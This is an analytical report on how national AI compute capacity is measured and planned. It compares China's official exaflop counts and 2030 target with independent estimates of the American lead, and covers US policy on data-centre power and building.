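# Planning national AI compute capacity against a rival's industrial lead

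## What national compute capacity is and how it is counted

AI compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centres. A country's compute capacity is the total processing power that it hosts, owns or can use on a given date. These three totals can differ a lot. For example, a data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company and do most of its work for a Chinese one.

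Governments now plan this capacity years ahead, and many take into account what a rival can manufacture, house and power. China has a numerical target for 2030. American strategists more often think in terms of a compute ratio, which is American capacity divided by China's. Both approaches depend on measuring capacity, and analysts disagree on how to do that. Estimates from the last three months of 2026 put the American lead over China between about 6 to 1 and 11 to 1. Part of that spread comes from uncertainty about where chips are and who uses them, and part from differences in what analysts choose to count.

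### Training, running and the chain behind them

Developers use compute for two kinds of work. The first is training, which produces a model. The developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its billions of internal numbers, step by step, until its predictions improve. A training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, and the chips need fast links because they exchange results at every step. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip), according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also cites expert estimates of millions of chips by 2030.

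Running a finished model, called inference, takes very little compute per answer, but the total grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations, and it can strain a developer badly. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports from November that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had begun cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for non-paying users to save scarce compute.

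Capacity for either purpose depends on a long supply chain. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs the chip. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, prints the design onto silicon wafers and cuts them into pieces called dies. The finished device has two core components, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The logic die does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores data and moves it in and out of the logic die. Memory makers build HBM separately, in stacks, and a packaging plant mounts logic and memory side by side on a common base. Server makers put several of these packages in a box with ordinary processors and network equipment, and a data centre houses, powers and cools the boxes.

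A shortage at any of these stages holds back everything after it. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, points out that Nvidia's older Hopper chips and newer Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, making more of one means making fewer of the other. A country with plenty of chips may still lack the electricity or water to run them. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model national AI power as a set of feedback loops, and in their model such a country can grow for a time and then stall.

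### Stock, flow and usable capacity

A country's stock of compute is what it has installed at a given date, and its flow is what it adds or produces in a year. This year's stock is last year's stock, plus the chips installed since, minus those that have failed or been retired.

Annual production and installed stock give very different pictures of the same rivalry. Writing for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. The unit expresses other chips as multiples of the B300, a recent Nvidia chip. No serious estimate of the ratio between installed stocks comes close, because China's stock includes several years of imported Nvidia chips. The American production figure also doesn't measure what is installed in the United States, since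 in practice it counts chips of American design, most of them made in Taiwan and delivered to buyers in many countries.

Installed chips are in turn only an upper limit on what a country can use. Usable capacity follows a simple rule:

usable capacity = the smaller of (what the chips can do, what the power can run) × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated performance that does useful work. A country with one million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that is the field's usual yardstick, would have a rated performance of about 1,000 exaflops at 16-bit precision (explained below). An H100, together with its share of the server and network around it, draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so the whole stock needs about 1.3 gigawatts. If the country's data centres can supply only one gigawatt to their computing equipment, some 770,000 of the chips can run. At a utilisation of 40%, which is respectable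 for a large training run, the country gets about 310 exaflops of useful work from a rated 1,000. Because power is the limit, another half million chips would add nothing, but another 0.3 gigawatts would add about 90 exaflops.

Strictly speaking, the rule applies to each site separately. An analyst who totals a country's chips and its power, then takes the smaller total, will overestimate capacity if some sites have spare power while others have unused chips.

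### The units, and what each leaves out

The simplest unit is the chip. Customs officers and smuggling investigators count chips because those are what they find in shipments, and the count requires no assumptions about performance. But it is a poor measure of capacity. Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so a million of Nvidia's would provide far more capacity than a million of Huawei's.

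National compute capacity can be measured in exaflops by adding up the arithmetic that all of a country's chips can do per second. An exaflop, in this usage, is a billion billion operations per second. A petaflop is a thousandth of that, and a zettaflop, which Clancy and Naugle propose as the measure of a nation's AI power, is a thousand exaflops. These totals depend on the precision of the operations counted. A chip can multiply numbers written with 16 bits, 8 bits or, on some models, 4 bits, and each halving of the precision roughly doubles the number of operations per second. An H100 does about one petaflop at 16-bit precision and about two at 8-bit. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" figure, twice as high again, for calculations in which the chip can skip over zeros. The same machine can therefore appear in different tables as one, two or four petaflops, and an exaflops total without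 a stated precision could be out by a factor of four even if every figure in it is correct.

H100-equivalents express each chip's rated performance as a multiple of the H100's, and B300-equivalents do the same with the B300. These units let analysts add up old and new chips from both America and China, and most independent estimates now use them. The conversion between the two units depends on numerical precision. At 16 bits, a B300 does roughly two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100, so the 6.89 million B300-equivalents of American production would be about 17 million H100-equivalents. At 4 bits, a format the H100 does not support, the B300's advantage is much larger.

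H100-equivalents count only a chip's arithmetic, and the most important thing they omit is memory. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), chips have to read the model's internal numbers from memory. Suppose a 70-gigabyte model runs on a single H100, whose memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second. Each complete reading takes 21 milliseconds, so a single conversation can't run faster than about 48 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators partly get around this by serving many users with each reading. The H200, which the Institute for Progress describes as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, has the same arithmetic speed and about 43% more memory bandwidth. It usually counts as one H100-equivalent, yet it could serve that conversation at nearly 70 tokens per second.

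How two chips compare depends on the task. The Institute for Progress compared the H200 with Blackwell and found them nearly equal for many inference workloads, but Blackwell had an advantage of up to five times on the inference it does best and 1.5 times in training. Based on the training figure, a Chinese laboratory with access to Hopper chips such as the H200 could match an American training cluster at about 50% extra cost. The institute expected the gap to widen if developers learned to exploit Blackwell's low-precision features.

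The equivalents also leave out the links between chips and the software that runs on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a Chinese chip-to-chip network with less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink, and weaker support for Chinese chips in the standard programming tools. Rated performance would not show either weakness, but both evidently mattered to developers. Epoch AI found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western hardware.

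The last common unit is the gigawatt of IT load, meaning the electric power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power is hard to conceal because substations and cooling plants appear in permits and satellite pictures. However, announcements do not always separate IT load from a site's total draw. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China's very large facilities draw on average 1.34 watts for each watt that reaches the computers. At that ratio, a site drawing one gigawatt in total would have about 0.75 gigawatts of IT load. Gigawatts also don't measure how much computing the power supports. Anthropic, an American AI developer, told the US government in 2025 that the latest Chinese chips were nominally competitive on compute but needed substantially more power. If so, the same number of gigawatts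 would mean less computing in China than in the United States.

### China's official count

The Chinese government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing power, the part of the country's computing suited to AI. At the end of June 2026 the total was 2,185 exaflops, 177% more than a year before. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, reports the figure as announced by Xie Cun, the industry ministry's communications chief, and labels it FP16, which means it is measured at 16-bit precision.

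An H100 does about one petaflop at 16 bits, so the official total of 2,185 exaflops, or 2,185,000 petaflops, equals about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If the ministry had counted at 8 bits, where an H100 does two petaflops, the same total would equal only 1.1 million.

Other official bodies count compute on the same basis. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, gives 788 exaflops at FP16 for June 2025. The industry ministry announced 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration later published the same total as 1.59 million petaflops, also at FP16. The newest figure, from *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), is 2,592 exaflops for the end of September 2026, up 146% from a year earlier. That article omits the precision,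 but nothing in it suggests a change of method. The table also includes a figure for September 2025, calculated from the growth rate.

| End of | Official stock, exaflops | H100-equivalents at 16-bit | Net addition since previous row, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million | |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 (implied) | 1.1 million | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million | 536 |
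| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million | 595 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million | 407 |

The yearly growth of the stock slowed from 177% in June 2026 to 146% in September, but the flow was still rising. China added about 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. The jump in the last quarter of 2025 may reflect a burst of deliveries, or it may be partly due to how facilities report at the end of the year.

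周 and 唐 also report that 71.4% of the rack space in the country's computing facilities was occupied in June 2026. This is not a utilisation rate in the sense of the rule above, because it covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and a full rack may still hold idle chips. The state can direct only part of the stock. Global Times reports that a national platform could assign work to 110,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, which is about 7% of the total. Monitoring is also incomplete. IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) quotes Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, as saying that a unified live database now covers 70% of the country's computing resources.

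### Why independent estimates come out lower

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is the best-known attempt outside China to work out who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch starts from its own estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its study of large data centres. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling, while five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million, with a little over one million owned by Chinese companies.

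A New York Times analysis quoted in the newsletter *Weekly* gives a similar figure. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the newspaper drew on Epoch AI among other groups.

The official figure of 1,590 exaflops corresponds to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, some 40 to 50% more than either estimate. Several factors could explain the gap, but the public record is not enough to determine how much each contributes.

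Smuggled chips are the obvious candidate to explain the gap of 450,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI excludes them from its count, but Chinese data centres that run them have no particular reason to omit them from their returns. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, and reports of at least tens of thousands of chips in 2025. An A100 does arithmetic at about a third of an H100's speed, so these chips would probably account for less than half of the gap, though the real volume of smuggling may be higher.

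Coverage also affects the totals. Epoch AI's Chinese total includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. A government count of everything suited to AI would presumably also include chips from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Hygon, and older cards that Epoch AI's "leading AI chips sold in recent years" would exclude. A national count should also go by location, and so include foreign companies' machines in China. If some operators reported the manufacturers' sparse figures, their contribution to the official total would be double what it should be. There is no direct evidence that they did, but it can't be ruled out because the announcements give no breakdown by chip.

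Epoch AI's estimate is based on sales, so it should be somewhat above a count of installed machines. In its work on memory shipments, Epoch AI cautions that chips reach data centres some time after they ship, that some may never be deployed and that older ones depreciate. The estimate is instead well below the count, so the other factors must together have a larger effect than the gap alone suggests.

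### How the choice of count moves the ratio

The estimated American lead depends on which of these sources is used. Based on Epoch AI's ownership shares, the five American firms alone had about 13 times China's compute at the end of 2025. With the official Chinese total in place of Epoch AI's, the ratio is about nine.

Pilz and Khan count compute in several ways in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress. They project an American advantage of about 11 to 1 by the location of data centres, 8.1 to 1 by the home country of the user, 10 to 1 for the top five developers, and 6.2 to 1 by memory bandwidth.

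The difference between 11 and 8.1 comes largely from Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. If this rented capacity explained the whole difference, it would equal about a third of the capacity located in China. Other estimates are higher and much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and describes the lower end as more likely if press reports are accurate. It also cites a simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that estimates about one million, which would raise China's access to compute by at least 80%. With that increase, a lead of 11 to 1 by location would shrink to about 6 to 1 by user. The uncertainty about rented capacity is at least as large as the difference between the two definitions.

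The lower ratio for memory bandwidth probably reflects the chips China has been able to buy. American export rules long limited chips mainly by arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with far less arithmetic speed than the H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth. A stock with many such chips is much better suited to serving a finished model to many users than its total in exaflops suggests.

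Other published figures fall within the same range. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9 to 1, and Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, *America and China*, gives roughly 7 to 1. Both could be right about the hardware. A planner needs the count by location to know what a government could seize or switch off in a crisis, and the count by user to know how quickly Chinese companies can train and serve models.

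One count can also change without the other. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced rules that, as Lim reports, prevent overseas data centres with advanced AI chips from selling computing power to companies headquartered in China. If enforcement works, the ratio by user should rise towards the ratio by location, even if neither country installs another chip.

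## China's case for catching up by state targets

Rules like those of 16 November help explain how Chinese officials plan. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia or buys American chips can lose access when Washington changes a regulation. The Chinese government therefore wants enough capacity inside China, and it wants more of that capacity to run on Chinese chips. It has published a capacity target, but outsiders know about the required share of Chinese chips mostly from press reports.

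### The ministry's target for 2030

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants to raise intelligent computing capacity from 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. The target is one of 13 indicators in the opening table of its five-year plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The ministry published the plan on 7 September 2026 (Ma, 2026, *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030*).

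The ministry doesn't state the numerical precision of its target, but its starting figure is the official 16-bit total, so the target is presumably 16-bit too. That would be about 9.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly half the world total that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025.

The ministry expects telecoms operators and larger internet companies to invest 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) from 2026 to 2030 in information infrastructure of all kinds, including mobile base stations and fibre. News reports often pair this sum with the target as if it were the cost of meeting it. The same table gives 3.7 trillion yuan for the previous five years, so the ministry expects about six times the computing capacity from a total that barely rises. Some money will presumably move from mobile networks to data centres, and some spending on data centres probably falls outside the count.

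The ministry also calls for the "orderly" deployment of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 and more accelerator cards (boards that carry AI chips), but doesn't say how many clusters it wants. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each at the end of June, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). The plan calls for operators to do more to adapt to domestic chips, but doesn't set a target for those chips' share.

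One cluster of the larger size, the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, already runs entirely on Chinese hardware. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, describes a visit to it for Global Times. It holds 100,000 cards in a hall of about 2,000 square metres, and staff cool the machines by immersing them in a liquid that carries off heat as it evaporates. By late August the cluster had been running for more than a month, and Li reports that it could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if used only for inference. The card count alone doesn't show how it compares with an American cluster of the same size.

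### How fast capacity has to grow

The yearly growth that the target requires depends on the starting date. From the 2,185 exaflops of mid-2026, with four and a half years to go, it is:

(9,800 ÷ 2,185)^(1/4.5) − 1 ≈ 40% a year

The stock grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, so the ministry could reach its target even if growth slowed to less than a quarter of that rate.

| Starting from | Official stock, exaflops | Growth needed per year | Net addition needed per quarter, exaflops |
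|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 44% | 411 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 40% | 423 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 37% | 424 |

The last column is the more demanding measure. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total for the end of March, which means China added 292 exaflops in the first quarter of 2026, 303 in the second and 407 in the third. If every later quarter matched the third, the stock would reach about 9,500 exaflops at the end of 2030, 3% short of the 9,800 target. If the stock kept growing at September's yearly rate of 146%, it would pass the target around March 2028.

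A single quarter's figures are limited evidence. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) cites the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, as reporting over 2,450 exaflops at the end of July. Combined with the ministry's totals, that would mean China added about 265 exaflops in July and only about 140 in the next two months. The two agencies may count differently, or large sites may report in batches.

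These net additions don't include replacements for retired chips. Even so, 424 exaflops a quarter is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year, at least four times what Feith's estimates imply Huawei will produce in 2026.

### What the government has adopted and what is only reported

As far as the public record shows, China's plan for a national data-centre grid is still a draft. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described it in June 2026, citing people familiar with the plan who said that discussions were at an early stage and details could change. The state would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of data centres, and companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them and link them by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Government bonds and state funds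 would pay for most of the plan. The 2 trillion yuan excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already projected investment of this size, around 2 trillion yuan, in January 2025, when they launched guidelines for national data infrastructure. Trivium called the amount "peanuts". It comes to about $60 billion a year, against the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to spend in 2026 alone. Bloomberg points out that Chinese data centres cost less to build, but not by enough to close a roughly twelvefold gap in spending.

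Officials have since emphasized private money. On 18 June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, with the government coordinating and guiding, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). At the end of July, another spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave a larger figure of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in computing networks by 2030, as reported in Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang expected most of it to come from companies. A commentary by the state broadcaster CCTV, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026), attributes the 4 trillion to unnamed institutions' estimates, so the figure is better read as a forecast than a budget. It also exceeds the industry ministry's 3.8 trillion for all information infrastructure,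 which suggests that the two bodies count different things.

The 2028 date is better supported, since *算力互联互通行动计划*, a 2025 action plan from the industry ministry, already set the goal of connecting most of the country's public computing under common standards by then. Running the connected sites as one machine will take longer. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, quoted in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), expects the network to coordinate work only among selected participants over the next five years. He thinks it could be one or two decades before users can draw on many providers without knowing where their work runs.

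Chinese officials have not confirmed the 80% share. The National Data Administration's action plan of November 2026 repeats the aim of a national network, but Yicai's summary, *国家数据局组织实施数字经济发展“十五五”行动计划* (2026), gives neither a domestic share nor a sum of money.

Stricter rules already apply to parts of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Since August 2025 the government has required data centres to buy at least 50% of their chips from Chinese suppliers. By November 2025 it had banned foreign accelerators from state-funded projects, and officials reportedly told projects less than 30% complete to remove Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts. An 80% minimum for a mostly state-funded grid would be looser than that ban if it applied only to chips, but it may cover other equipment too, or sites with private capital.

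A quota's effect also depends on whether officials count chips or measure computing power. Suppose a data centre installs 80 of Huawei's best chips and 20 of Nvidia's. If each Nvidia chip is five to eight times as powerful, as Feith estimates for the leading models, the Nvidia chips supply 56 to 67% of the computing power. The site would meet an 80% quota for domestic chips by number but fall far short of it by computing power. The difference would be smaller with the older Nvidia chips that Washington has been willing to sell to China.

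### Placing computing near cheap power

In 2022 the government launched East Data, West Computing, a programme that directs computing demand from the crowded east towards the west, where land is cheap and wind and solar power are plentiful. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) describes the resulting layout of eight national hubs, ten clusters and three zones where officials plan computing and electricity together.

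A company in Shanghai sends its data over fibre to a western site, which runs the job and returns the result. This suits training because no user is waiting for an answer. Inference can move too if the network is fast enough. By the end of 2025 the delay between any province and the eight hubs was under 20 milliseconds, according to the NDRC. The single H100 in the earlier example took about that long to produce one token, so somebody chatting with a model would hardly notice the delay. Applications that need faster responses have to run close to their users, and the ministry's plan also provides for smaller regional and local sites.

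The electricity savings can be large. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and that the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months of the year. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a price cut of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour saves about 88 million yuan a year. At Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger desert, four dedicated lines connect a 500-megawatt solar plant to a nearby computing park. A China Mobile manager told Xinhua that the location saves 100 million yuan a year in electricity compared with the eastern coast.

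Local governments compete for these projects. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in computing vouchers (廉, 2026). Demand in the west has sometimes lagged behind construction, and ServerNews mentions idle data centres. More recently, though, builders in Zhongwei have begun working through the winter because orders rose sharply this year, according to CCTV's *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026).

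### The argument for state targets

A chipmaker that is behind has trouble catching up in an open market. Customers prefer the leader's chips, so the follower earns less to spend on improvements, and programmers have little reason to write software for hardware that few people use. Guaranteed orders can break this cycle by giving the chipmaker revenue, a reason to expand, and production experience that helps its engineers raise the share of dies that work. A wafer costs about the same to process whether a third or two-thirds of its dies work, so doubling that share roughly halves the cost of each working die.

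Chinese officials and state media argue for catching up across the whole supply chain. CCTV's commentary calls this "full-chain coordination", in which chips, models, computing centres and applications develop together. Guo Liang of CAICT says in People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) that the high target mainly serves the long-term needs of Chinese AI, and that planners also considered industrial development, technological competition and security. State companies can support the effort as customers and investors. China Mobile has contracted more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres and plans to invest in chip companies, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

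In 财联社's *国家发改委回应大规模投建算力网* (2026), Li Chao of the NDRC calls it "completely wrong" to attribute Chinese competitiveness to subsidies, and instead credits fierce competition in a huge home market and a complete industrial system. For AI chips this is only partly convincing, because the ban on foreign accelerators in state-funded projects removes the strongest competitor from that part of the market. Customers there can't switch to foreign chips, so domestic suppliers have less reason to fix what those customers dislike.

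Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek was steered towards Huawei hardware for training but went back to Nvidia. This counts against domestic chips, but a supporter of quotas could answer that Huawei will only solve its training problems if large customers stay and work through them. Learning this way also requires manufacturing capacity. The most advanced stable production process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, was already running at over 93% of capacity, so more guaranteed orders would help mainly by giving SMIC a reason to build more.

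The case for planning chips and electricity together is stronger, because power lines take years to build and someone has to commit to them before the data centres exist. Li's article for Global Times cites official projections that Chinese computing centres will use around 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, up from 170 billion in 2025. A public target gives grid companies a rough idea of the load to expect. State Grid, which runs most of the country's network, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026). But Li Chao acknowledged in June that obstacles remained in how officials plan and price electricity for computing.

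Security is the third part of the argument, and probably the one that matters most to the leadership. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the *2025-2026 Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry*, says the plan aims to make supply chains "immune to export controls and other sanctions". The planners have good reason to want this. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to Chinese customers, yet Bloomberg found in June that shipments had not begun, and the November rules then threatened the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. A domestic chip is safe from both kinds of interruption once it is installed, but making more may still depend on foreign suppliers, because Chinese factories produce too little high-bandwidth memory for the accelerators Huawei wants to build.

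### Whether the target is a floor, a forecast or a ration

The ministry doesn't say whether its target of 9,800 exaflops is binding. China's national five-year plans normally label their main indicators as binding or expected, but the table in the ministry's plan has no such labels.

The growth figures suggest that the target is a minimum, since capacity could rise far more slowly than it has in the past year and still meet it. The ministry also lists its infrastructure programme under the heading of building "moderately ahead" of need. A minimum is useful to chipmakers and grid companies, even if nobody expects capacity to stop there, because they can count on a market of at least that size. The target would be harder to meet if China lost access to imported chips, because domestic factories alone would have to supply 424 exaflops a quarter.

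There is also evidence that officials regard the target as a forecast. On 20 November Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a research institute under the ministry, said that capacity could approach 10,000 exaflops by 2030, which is within about 2% of the target. He used the phrase 有望冲击, which Chinese speakers use for a goal that takes some effort. *2026世界计算大会：智算规模占比2030年将超九成* (常 and 姚, 2026) reports that he expected inference to make up 85% of demand and the hubs and coordination zones to host nearly 90% of capacity. Because the institute advises the ministry, his forecast is weak evidence that the target is right, but it suggests that people close to the planning expect growth to slow a great deal.

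Third, the target may help to ration scarce chips. Fang Lei, who chairs the Chinese cloud company 九章云极, told 王 and 杨 (2026), in *从一度电到“一度算力”*, that high-performance computing was in short supply while most customers struggled to use more than 20% of their GPUs in any single application. He has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells computing by the amount used, but officials have similar worries. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, told China Daily that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies could find and use the capacity. In a shortage, terms like "orderly" and "matching supply and demand" can mean deciding who gets the chips.

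Of the three, a floor fits the evidence best. The government has too little control over most of the compute stock to ration it, because companies are expected to provide most of the investment and the national platform can assign work to only a small part of the stock. Rationing better describes state-funded projects, where officials can influence the location and the ban on foreign accelerators limits which chips an operator may buy.

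## The American case for outbuilding the rival

The Chinese government has set a compute target for 2030, though it only partly controls the companies that will have to meet it. The United States has several times as much compute but no comparable target, and supporters of outbuilding don't see the lack of one as a fault. They argue that the leading country should respond to a rival's industrial strength by building faster, and that American companies will do so if the government removes obstacles.

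Supporters of outbuilding China point out that it adds power plants faster than the United States and that its officials can override local objections to a project. America is stronger in chips and capital, but a slow grid could waste that advantage by leaving chips without electricity. Supporters also believe that a lead tends to grow, because a developer with more computing power can train better models, which bring in customers and the money to buy more computing power.

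### Companies set the quantity

*The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of GDP. The $760 billion mentioned earlier is a different count of much the same spending.

Each company decides how much computing it can sell or use, and that total is the sum of their decisions rather than a figure any official chose. This has some advantages over a plan. The companies risk mostly their own money, and they can change an order when a better chip appears without waiting for anyone to revise a national target.

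The drawback is that they may all overestimate demand at once, and some of the financing would make such a mistake worse. In July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion to help OpenAI lease a data-centre campus in Ohio, according to *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026). If demand for AI fell and OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would owe the money just as its chip sales were falling.

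Overbuilding is less harmful for a national planner than for shareholders, because a bankrupt company's data centre is still in the country and someone else can buy it cheaply and run it. But overbuilding could limit later capacity, since investors who have lost money on one generation of data centres may not pay for the next, and the United States has no public programme large enough to replace their investment.

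### What the government does, and whether it has a target

The federal government influences where and how quickly companies can build. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, identifies stagnant energy capacity and slow permits as obstacles. It recommends exempting many data-centre projects from full environmental review, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power plants running, and giving priority to new plants that can run on demand. For chip factories, it recommends removing policy conditions on federal subsidies that are unrelated to the taxpayer's return. President Trump signed an executive order on permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the day the plan was published.

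As far as the public record shows, the federal government has no target for AI compute in exaflops or for data-centre power in gigawatts. The closest thing is Trump's promise, in his speech that day, that the country would build as much new electricity capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* puts China's additions in 2024 at 429 gigawatts and the United States' at 51, so even matching China's 2024 total would have taken an eightfold increase within months. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security, published the following June, does not include the promise in its list of AI measures.

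In 2026 the government has become more involved in individual sites. The Ohio campus stands on federal property, and Smith reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is helping decide which AI company receives the government-controlled power there. In November the Army offered long leases at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to developers of power plants and data centres. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Army won't consider proposals for a data centre alone.

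Requiring developers to bring their own power also helps to address public opposition to data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that polls show data centres are unpopular, and that legislators have proposed legislation to block new ones even in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, where developers have usually been welcome. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, want a national moratorium. The administration has responded with a voluntary pledge to protect households from higher electricity bills. ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026) reports that the administration brought in governors and electricity companies in July, and Pineda's *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs* (2026) counts more than 200 new signatories. But people also worry about pollution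 and losing their jobs to AI, which the pledge does not address.

### OpenAI's hundred gigawatts a year

The best-known proposal with a numerical target came from OpenAI. The Action Plan had called for businesses to tell the government which regulations hindered AI (Axios, 2025), and OpenAI responded on 27 October 2025 with a letter to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. In the letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, recommended a national target of 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, about twice what the country added in 2024. He called the difference between Chinese and American additions the "electron gap", a phrase the company had used a month earlier in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025).

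Lehane's target is for the whole electricity system, so it covers ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI data centres worldwide will probably use more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. A single year of building at Lehane's rate would add about that much capacity, but it would supply less power in practice because capacity is the maximum a plant can generate. Solar and wind farms, which made up most of China's additions in 2024, produce well below their maximum on average.

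OpenAI had committed to 10 gigawatts of data centres under its Stargate programme. If all of that power reached the computing equipment, it could run about 7.7 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Newer chips would provide more computing for the same power. China's national compute target for 2030 is equivalent to about 9.8 million H100s.

To reach 100 gigawatts a year, Lehane wanted Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories to transformers, AI servers and AI data centres. He also asked for grants and loans for manufacturers, a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and rare earths, faster approval of transmission lines, and quicker grid connections for data centres that agree to cut their use at peak times. OpenAI would benefit from most of this, which is a reason for caution about its forecast that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth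 over three years. The plan also looks hard to staff, since OpenAI estimates that its own projects would need 20% of the country's existing workforce in trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics over five years.

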